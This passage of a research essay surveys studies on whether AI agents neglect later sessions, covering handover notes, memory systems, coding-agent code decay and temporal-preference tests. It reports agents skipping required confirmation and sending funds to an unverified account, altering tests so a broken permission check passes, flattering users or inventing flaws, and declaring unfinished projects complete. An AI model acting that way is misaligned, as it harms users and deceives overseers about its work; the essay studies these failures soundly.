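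An agent that has just supplied the Redis address and watched the tests pass already understands the fact it would write down, as with the worlds that lost almost nothing. Inability of the kind Liu found therefore doesn't explain why the agent would leave out the Redis line, though it can explain a bad note about a half-solved problem.

### Taking over unfinished code

Liu's worlds are artificial, and he doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to software. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what notes are worth in real repositories. They interrupted a coding agent during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failure. This produced 181 half-finished repositories. A second agent then took over each of them four times,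 with different information about what had happened:

- the repository and the original task only
- the raw trace, meaning every command, edit and result so far
- free-form notes that a model had written from that trace
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the last test command and what remained uncertain

Qwen3.6-27B did the first part of every task and wrote the notes. Qwen and two other open models, Gemma and Devstral, each took over all 181 repositories. In the table, an event is either an action by the agent or a result from a tool.

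| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Free notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma, median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral, median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Qwen, tasks solved (%) | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma, tasks solved (%) | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Devstral, tasks solved (%) | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

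Notes lowered the median number of events by 20 to 46 per cent. The reductions are smaller when KC and Budathoki compare runs from the same repository one by one, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 38 per cent for Qwen with free notes and 1 to 18 per cent for Gemma with structured notes. Both kinds of notes had a statistically significant effect on the number of tasks solved with Devstral, but neither did with Qwen or Gemma. A good note therefore mostly saves work, and a benchmark that counts only solved tasks would miss much of its value.

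These figures give a rough estimate of s. If free notes save Qwen about a third of 99 events, and half of those events are actions because each action brings back one result, then s is about 16 actions. Suppose an agent can write such a note in one action and the note adds no burden. If a successor is certain to take over the task, the agent should write the note unless its later-session weight is below 1/16, or about 0.06. If only one note in ten reaches a successor, the threshold rises to about 0.6. A missing note would therefore indicate an extreme bias in the first case but perhaps only a mild one in the second.

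Counting the note as one action may understate the resources needed to write it. KC and Budathoki used a separate model call to read the log and write up to 1,600 tokens, and they left the resources used by that call out of their comparison. An agent that writes its own note already has the log in its context, but writing the note still uses output tokens and perhaps some of the turn limit.

Notes sometimes failed to help. KC and Budathoki found cases where a compact note left out the exact test command the successor needed, and others where the successor trusted a mistaken interpretation instead of checking the code. In one pytest task, the successor succeeded with the raw trace or free notes but failed with structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. When Gemma took over the 110 repositories whose tasks were still unsolved, it solved 19 without notes, 17 with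 free notes and 18 with structured notes. These results show no benefit from notes, and the differences are too small to show harm.

The successor in this experiment always continues the same task, so p is 1. As in LaMer's repeated attempts, the model doesn't have to predict which facts a different task will need.

### Notes against the record

In Liu's worlds and in the takeover experiment, successors generally did best when they had the full record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda et al., 2026) found the same on 739 synthetic tasks in which a model continues another's work. A structured summary beat an equally long excerpt of the most recent transcript for five of the six models, but the complete history beat both for all six. GPT-5.4 scored 89.7 out of 100 with the recent transcript, 92.8 with the summary and 94.5 with the complete history. Summaries can also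 preserve a fact without conveying its importance. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) found that when an approval was missing and the next agent should have stopped, handovers often mentioned the missing approval as something the agent could ignore.

The full record is no longer the best option when it gets too long to use. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with MemoryArena, a set of tasks in which each session depends on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, for instance, an agent buys a camera body in one session and must choose a lens that fits it in the next. Other tasks involve planning a group trip, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and deriving results in mathematics and physics.

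With GPT-5.1 mini as the agent and the full history in its context, average success across the five kinds of task was 16 per cent. Four memory systems that extract, summarise or otherwise process the history scored between 12 and 15 per cent, and four that search it scored between 17 and 23 per cent. On web search, where the record of a task runs to about 120,000 tokens, the agent succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the full history and 10 to 24 per cent with the memory systems. The full history worked better for shopping, where the agent made 58 per cent of the purchases correctly, compared with 27 to 50 per cent with the memory systems. No system completed any of the group trips.

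These low success rates are weaker evidence about memory than they seem. The agent completed only 1 per cent of the shopping tasks even with the full history, so missing notes cannot explain its failures. Each task also requires six correct purchases, so even if each purchase independently had a 58 per cent chance of being correct, the agent would complete only about 4 per cent of the tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the agent failed partly because nobody trained it together with the memory system. Luo's training experiments, which greatly raised success on another series of linked purchases, make this plausible.

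A later session also has to find the right note. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested three ways of storing the LoCoMo conversations and three ways of searching them. They stored raw three-turn excerpts, facts extracted by a model, or a summary of each session. GPT-5 mini then answered 1,540 questions, using the five highest-ranked entries from the search for each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

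| Stored as | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Both, reranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw excerpts | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Averaged over storage methods, accuracy ranges from 57 to 77 per cent depending on the search method, a difference of 20 points. Averaged over search methods, it ranges from 66 to 73 per cent depending on what the system stored. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the storage method at 3 to 8 points, but their table shows a difference of 13 points under keyword search. Either way, the search method mattered more. Raw excerpts, which take no model calls to write, did best under two of the three search methods.

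The study covers one model and one collection of conversations, and its explanation of the errors is less clear than the table. Yuan and colleagues attribute most wrong answers to "retrieval failure", but they include some failures of writing, where the stored text never contained the necessary detail.

The effort that a note saves therefore depends on what else the next session can read. If the next agent can search old transcripts, it may find the Redis address in a command or two, so the note saves only those commands instead of a dozen. An agent might then be right to skip the note. If the next agent has neither the note nor a searchable transcript, it needs the full dozen commands.

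### Notes that mislead

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's own notes from an ordinary session can cause serious mistakes in a later one. In the main experiment, an agent carries out a routine chore, such as deleting benchmark results from a developer's folder. When it asks for confirmation, the user tells it to go ahead without checking. The agent then saves a note, in one case writing that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, with the note in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied a payment configuration that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It did so in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

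Across 300 simulated high-stakes situations, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check less than 1 per cent of the time when it had no memory. With its own notes, it did so 66 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of situation, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58 per cent of the time. Newer models were less affected. In the 200 situations that called for checking with the user, the rate rose from about 1 per cent to 16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, and from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

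Part of the problem is how the notes are worded. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how widely each note applied, and it judged 93 per cent of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. Permission for one occasion had usually become a standing rule. But careful wording would not be enough, because notes the model rated narrow still led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79 against 86 per cent). Agents also overgeneralised from raw transcripts, though usually less than from notes.

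Correct technical notes could also do damage. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code that they could not edit. They often recorded a procedure like "when a test disagrees, update the test". Liang and colleagues then gave them the reverse situation, in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. In 3 per cent of runs without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect. The rate was 1 per cent with a raw transcript of the earlier sessions and 82 per cent with its own notes. After a single earlier session, the rate was already 54 per cent.

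Notes about people had similar effects. After a user asked for kindness during a bad time, Sonnet 4.6's notes made it prefer that user's poem to a better one in 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 21 per cent. When users complained about lenient feedback, Opus 4.7's notes made it claim to find flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

These rates don't estimate how often notes cause harm in practice, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks to which the notes should not apply and loaded the notes automatically at the start of the session. Five of the six models come from the Claude family. The notes also concerned preferences and procedures, which are easier to overgeneralise than a plain fact such as a database address, although a fact can go out of date.

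Still, the results show that h can be much larger than the effort of reading a few extra lines. Suppose a note saves 12 tool calls in one session out of ten, so p × s is 1.2. If in one session out of 250 it leads to a mistake that takes the equivalent of 1,000 calls to repair, h is 4, and the note's expected worth is −2.8. An agent that gives later sessions full weight should then not write the note, even if writing it takes no effort. Now suppose a grader gives an immediate reward worth one call for writing a note. An agent with w = 0 would write the harmful note for the reward, but an agent with w = 1 still would not.

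Writing more notes is therefore not always better. If a model writes fewer notes after training, it may have become more short-sighted, or it may have learned which notes do harm.

### The decision to write, and the training behind it

In nearly all these experiments, the agent didn't choose whether to write a note. Liu requested one after every life. KC and Budathoki had a model write notes from a log after the interruption. In the experiments by He and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, the memory system automatically stored something after every session. These experiments can measure the value and quality of notes, but not how often an agent would choose to write one.

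Liang and colleagues gave the agent slightly more choice. Their prompt reminded it to use its memory tool, but it could end the session without saving anything. After users complained about lenient feedback, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 wrote a note every time, while Opus 4.7 wrote one in 70 per cent of sessions. Opus 4.7 may have cared less about later sessions, or it may have judged that a complaint made in frustration was not worth recording. Given how such notes affected its later judgement, leaving the complaint out would have been sensible. Finding out how often agents write notes without a reminder requires observing real coding projects, and separating agents' ability from how much they value later sessions requires a test designed to do so.

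None of these studies varied how the models were trained, so they lack a before-and-after comparison, as the memory-training experiments did. The models Liu tested differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna learned more from its own history than GPT-6 Luna but lost a larger share of it in the chain, 48 per cent against 30. Reinforcement learning on single tasks could have caused that difference, but so could any other change OpenAI made between the two models.

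## What coding agents leave behind in practice

An agent that works in a repository leaves code, tests and documentation for the next session as well as notes, and all of these are persistent memory. Writing one helper function instead of pasting the same lines in five places takes some effort now and may save effort later, so the inequality from the first section applies here too. If an attempt is scored only with the trainer's own tests, the agent gets no extra reward for writing the helper function or for adding a test to catch future mistakes. Training that made models neglect later sessions could therefore affect the code as well as the notes.

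Agents decide much of what they leave behind in ordinary projects, unlike in most of the handover experiments, though the people who instruct them and review their work also influence it.

### Projects that outlast a session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its tool calls.) According to a summary of the article, agents tried to do too much at once, ran out of context partway through and left broken, undocumented code. Agents in later sessions saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end.

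Agents that leave half-built code with no explanation seem to have misjudged how much work would fit in their context, though they can appear not to care about their successors. Running out of context in the middle of a feature also spoils the current session's work, so even an agent with w = 0 has a reason to avoid it. The agents may also have expected to finish, and so seen no later session to write for. Declaring a half-finished project complete is also a mistake about the project's current state.

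Anthropic's remedy began with a separate setup session, in which an "initializer" agent broke the product specification into a list of features and prepared a setup script and a progress log. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that the design of the harness substantially affected how well agents did long coding work. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, says a developer can build a working version of this setup in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

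Anthropic's claim is about the whole harness, which changed several terms of the inequality at once. Smaller tasks left room in the context window for a handover, and the instructions made the handover part of the job. The log and the feature list made it obvious that other sessions would follow. An agent that put little weight on later sessions could do well in such a harness by following the instructions.

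According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, the habit was gone and the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning could have caused the habit, since some trainers give no reward to an attempt that hits a limit, but then the model would have learned to stop early to get its reward in the current episode. If Anthropic trained both models on task completion, such training doesn't inevitably produce the habit.

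Some newer products rely less on the working agent to take notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and updates the memories. The same service stores a log of every event outside the context window, and notes are less valuable because the harness can fetch parts of that log later. Dreaming also makes it harder to judge an agent by its memory folder, because the review process may have written a useful note even if the working agent wrote nothing.

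Models can maintain notes for a long time. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes a Claude agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps and used notes to track its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies across repeated context resets. But the agent was playing one continuous game, so the notes served a goal it was still pursuing.

### When agents extend their own code

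*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents build on their own earlier code. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and must extend its existing program. Each checkpoint runs in a fresh container with the files from the previous checkpoint but none of the conversation. Each checkpoint is therefore a separate session, and the working directory is the only persistent memory.

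In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool has to handle only Python at first, but the second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program has to rewrite much of it, while one that began with a general interface for parsers can add the new languages more easily. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests used to score its work.

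Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function, and gives each function f a mass that also depends on its number of lines:

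mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and ten 9-line functions with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 90, so erosion is 200/290, or 0.69, close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' code.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches and never moved the shared logic into a helper. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between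 the start and the end of a problem. The poor structure may explain some of that increase, but the programs had also grown.

Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar pattern in another benchmark, *EvoClaw*, which carries an agent's code through 98 milestones. Pass rates in that benchmark fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

On the same measures, 473 Python repositories on GitHub averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled commits in the repositories. These growth rates are hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large old one. The difference in average scores is more convincing, although many of the repositories had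 human reviewers and the agents' programs had none.

### Whether cleaner code paid off

Leaving code untidy shows a short-horizon bias only if tidier code would have been worth the effort. *SlopCodeBench* gives some evidence on this, because Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to improve the code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid, and the "plan-first" prompt required a written plan before any code. The standard prompt contained only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies.

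| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Dollars per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
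| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by a third to more than half, so these models can write much cleaner code than they do by default. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

The cleaner code brought no visible benefit later. The average checkpoint cost more, although later checkpoints should have become cheaper if the cleaner structure saved work. The agents also passed no more checkpoints than they did with the standard prompt. GPT 5.5 passed 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 29 with the standard one. On these figures, an agent that cared only about cost and passing tests would have had no reason to write the cleaner code, even if it gave full weight to the later checkpoints.

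That conclusion depends on the benchmark's short projects of three to eight checkpoints. The benefits of clean structure may take longer to outweigh the extra work, and clean structure also helps human readers, a benefit the benchmark doesn't measure. The prompts may also have reduced correctness in some other way, such as by discouraging checks that looked unnecessary, which could have hidden a benefit. Erosion and verbosity may also be poor measures of how easy a program is to extend. Still, the benchmark gives much stronger evidence that agents' code gets messier than that the agents made a bad tradeoff.

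### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from a real company looks more favourable to the agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

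Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise could have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate was 1.46 times the earlier output. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

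If the agents' code had quickly become hard to work with, these data might have shown some sign of it. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that were merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent. Developers' output rose from 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine. However, better models and heavier use during the same months could have hidden a growing burden.

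At the level of AI use in April 2026, maintenance pull requests, which include tests, documentation and cleanup, grew about 1.8 times, the same as pull requests overall. This company's developers and agents did not drop long-term upkeep in favour of new features. Bug fixes grew faster, 2.6 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes cleared a backlog of old bugs or repaired new ones.

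Meanwhile, people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Someone who doesn't read a change won't reject it for being badly structured. A steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence of good structure, and ten months may be too short for structural problems to cause reversals. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out slower damage.

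Other studies they cite have conflicting results on that slower damage. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study also led by He, found that adopting Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. In *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it.

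These field results also come from people and agents working together. Developers chose which changes to request, and their employer had publicly asked for more changes. Even a model that gave full weight to payoffs in later sessions would have received requests for quick, separate changes.

### Instruction files written by models

Many repositories now contain a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the agent's context at the start of a session. People write some of these files, and coding agents can generate others on command. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. The study ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks, with and without a model-written file. It also compared no file, a model-written file and the developers' file on 138 tasks collected from 12 lesser-known repositories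 whose developers had added their own files.

On SWE-bench, model-written files lowered average success by 0.5 points and raised average cost by 20 per cent. On the new tasks, they lowered success by 2 points and raised cost by 23 per cent. Neither change in success was statistically significant. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, also not significant, and increased cost by up to 19 per cent. They did significantly better than the model-written files.

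The agents did use the instruction files. They ran the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository when they had a file. Most of the files included an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant files in the repository any sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, wasted steps searching for instruction files that were already in its context.

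These results give another estimate of what a memory write is worth. With a model-written file, agents took on average 2.5 more steps per task on SWE-bench and 3.9 more on the new tasks, so p × s − h in the earlier inequality is about −2.5 or −3.9 steps per later session. If the aim is to save effort, an agent should not write such a file, however much it values later sessions. Any benefit would have to come from something the tests did not measure, such as code that follows the project's conventions.

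The models wrote these files by reading the repository, so the files mostly recorded things a later agent could read for itself, unlike the Redis address. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that instruction files contain only requirements the repository doesn't already document, which would include the Redis line. Their experiment had little chance to show the value of such a line, because they prepared the software environment before each agent started work. But in the interrupted tasks that KC and Budathoki studied, notes about what an earlier agent had done saved effort.

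In a smaller study of three Python repositories, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), context files made no detectable difference to correctness. The data rule out a benefit larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the context did reduce how often agents ran the full test suite unnecessarily.

### Competing explanations for the pattern

Agents in these studies left half-finished features, duplicated logic and overgrown functions, as a model with a short-horizon bias might. Context limits explain some of this, particularly the abandoned features in Anthropic's early experiments. They are less likely to explain the untidy code in *SlopCodeBench*. Agents there had two hours per checkpoint and no limit on turns, but most models took less than 15 minutes on average.

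Missing instructions account for more of it. That benchmark's standard prompt did not ask for code that would be easy to extend, and adding a short list of things to avoid reduced GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. We can't infer from this how much the model valued later checkpoints, because the list described good code directly and the model could follow it without considering what would happen to the program afterwards.

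The models also learned from human code, which has similar faults. Erosion rose over time in 53 per cent of the GitHub repositories. If agents had copied the average repository, their programs should have been less eroded than they were. But human programmers write many quick scripts, and a model asked for a small command-line tool may imitate those instead of a mature library.

Successive models show no clear sign of damage from reinforcement learning. Average erosion under the standard prompt fell across OpenAI's releases, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT 5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT 5.4 and 0.49 for GPT 5.5. It rose slightly across Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. If each company used more reinforcement learning on coding tasks with each release, and if that training reliably led models to neglect code structure, erosion should have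 risen in both series.

The falling series doesn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning either. OpenAI may have begun to reward clean code directly, as Cursor did with its reward for coding style, and such a reward could improve a model's code even if the model gave later sessions no weight. Like the models Liu compared, successive releases may also differ in more than their reinforcement learning. No company has reported deploying two versions of a coding agent that differ only in their reinforcement learning, so the state of real repositories cannot show how much that training contributed.

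## How the bias could be measured

Measuring the later-session weight w requires finding how large a later benefit must be before a model accepts a given loss now to get it. Economists similarly ask people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and several groups have put such questions to language models. Other researchers have had models play repeated games or decide what to keep in memory. These results help show what a test of w has to control for, though they don't give its value.

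### Money now or later

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The choices give a discount curve, which shows how much a dollar is worth to the model at each delay. The study compared the curves with two standard shapes:

exponential: D(n) = e^(−kn)

hyperbolic: D(n) = 1/(1 + kn)

Here n is the delay in months and k sets how fast the value falls. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbola, as people's choices tend to, and the hyperbola fitted better as models got larger. The study concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that weight depends on k as well as on the shape of the curve. With k = 0.05, a dollar five years away keeps a quarter of its value under a hyperbola and a twentieth under an exponential. With k = 1, it keeps less than 2 per cent under a hyperbola. The study also left models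 with inconsistent curves out of its main analysis, so the result applies only to models that seem to have a stable preference.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the discount rate k with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. People have a k of about 0.013 per day, so a sum loses half its value to them after about 77 days. The models' rates were between an eighth and a third of that, so a sum would take about 230 to 615 days to lose half its value. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

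These models look very patient, but some may be ignoring the delay. A model that always picks the larger number would also score as very patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for this with 960 questions about an investor who can have $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the investor's deadline is one to five years away, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only the smaller Claude models and some of the most advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models apparently used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

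*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar problem with smaller sums, up to about $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when waiting pays more and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, didn't show this pattern.

A model's answers also depend on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's choices move between a future-oriented prompt and a present-oriented one. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that reason before they answer, chose later options under the future-oriented prompt. Choices that follow the prompt may reflect how well a model follows instructions more than how much it values the future.

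Even stable answers wouldn't give a value for w, because these questions vary the delay, while w concerns the end of a session, and the next session may start ten minutes later. At the human rate of 0.013, a payoff tomorrow keeps almost 99 per cent of its value, so answers at that rate would give no reason to expect a model to neglect the Redis line. A model also gives up nothing by saying it would wait, and it could be patient about an imaginary investor's money while ignoring everything after its own session.

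An experimenter might instead try to read the preference from the model's internal activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues decoded a short-term or long-term preference from Qwen3-4B's activations with 99.2 per cent accuracy. They also raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 by pushing the activations in one direction. However, the same model failed the deadline questions. Even when a model has a clear internal representation of time, we can't infer how much it uses that representation when it makes a choice.

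### Repeated games

In a repeated game, a player can give something up now and benefit in later rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Seeing more history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. The 18 also include a much smaller fall, from 38 to 35 per cent over the same range, for Mistral-7B in a game about trusting a partner with money.

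It is tempting to take the decline as a loss of interest in the future, and the models' written reasoning did contain less forward-looking language when they saw more history. But the prompt told every player to maximise its long-term reward and said there was a 99 per cent chance of another round. With common payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If one defection makes the partner defect forever, defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, of which the player can expect 99. Cooperation then pays whenever

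w × 2 × 99 > 2

or w is above about 0.01. Even a very short-sighted player should cooperate with such a partner, and a player that gives the future full weight should defect if it expects the partner to defect whatever it does. Cooperation in these games therefore depends much more on what a model expects of its partner than on w.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They kept 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. This restored much of the cooperation, although the players' instructions and the chance of another round had not changed.

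Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a game about contributing to a shared fund. With 80 rounds ahead, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. Cooperation also rose in the three games the model had not trained on, from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 35 to 100 in the trust game and 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum of money. A modest amount of training can therefore change how a model plays in several repeated games, but it is less clear that this model learned to value the future. Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final action, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general. One way to check would be to announce the last round, when looking ahead no longer gives a reason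 to cooperate.

Written reasoning also had a large effect. In the game where the effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. To compare w between two models, researchers therefore have to give both the same opportunity to reason.

Krueger and colleagues studied small learning agents using a prisoner's dilemma played against a past self. This game avoids the problem of a partner because the agent's own last choice sets the current payoffs. With the original payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if w is above 1/2. Raising the later gain from 1 to 5 would lower that threshold to 0.1, and an experimenter could find w by trying several values of the later gain.

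In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), Krueger proposed running the game on language models to detect those that act to influence their future when their training should have given them no reason to. The main difficulty, according to the post, is how to tell the model its goal. A prompt can state the goal, but the result may depend heavily on the wording. Defecting is a mistake if the prompt asks for the highest total reward, while cooperating is a mistake if it asks for the highest reward at this step. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model in the game on immediate reward alone. This makes the goal clearer, but the fine-tuning could change the model's w, so the test would not measure the w it already had.

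A commenter on the post objected that a model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted person. One suggestion in reply was to move the test far from anything in the training data, perhaps with an invented language, so that simple imitation would not be enough. Krueger also worried that a capable model might recognise the game and behave differently, since the original paper is probably in its training data. A search of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no published run of this test on a language model.

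### Stated choices and tool calls

A model may say that something belongs in memory and still not write it there. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) compares what models say they would store with what they actually store, using a benchmark called the Memory-Clarification Boundary. Each item gives the model information from an earlier interaction and a later situation in which it might matter. The model can store the information permanently, use it only this once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, it should store a user's statement that they always prefer dark mode, but not a request to use a particular citation style for one report.

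Four models answered 70 items in two versions, naming an action in one and calling a tool to carry it out in the other. The two choices matched on 57 per cent of the items for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 24 per cent for Gemma4-E4B. Given how often Qwen chose each action, about 17 per cent of its choices would have matched by chance. For Gemma the figure is 31 per cent, so its tool calls matched its stated choices less often than expected by chance.

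Eighteen of the items needed permanent storage. Qwen chose storage for all 18 when it named its action, but failed to store 15 of them when it had to call a tool. A test that only asked Qwen what it would store would not have detected this failure. Gemma instead overused the memory-writing tool, calling it 41 times, 34 of them wrongly.

The difference may come partly from the prompts, because the tool version used different wording and gave the model a different role. The tools did not store anything, and the model could see the later situation when it chose, whereas an agent that has just found the Redis address cannot see the next task. *Learning What to Remember* includes this constraint in its formal definition of the problem. The agent chooses what to keep before it knows what it will need, and a mistake hurts it only at the later step where the missing fact matters.

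Watching what agents do with free time is also not enough to measure the bias. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that none of the agents it observed without a task tried to persist beyond the end of a session. Persisting would have brought those agents no later payoff, so they could have ignored the next session at any value of w.

### A direct test

A better test would give an agent a real opportunity to help a later session by giving up something measurable. The following design uses the Redis example.

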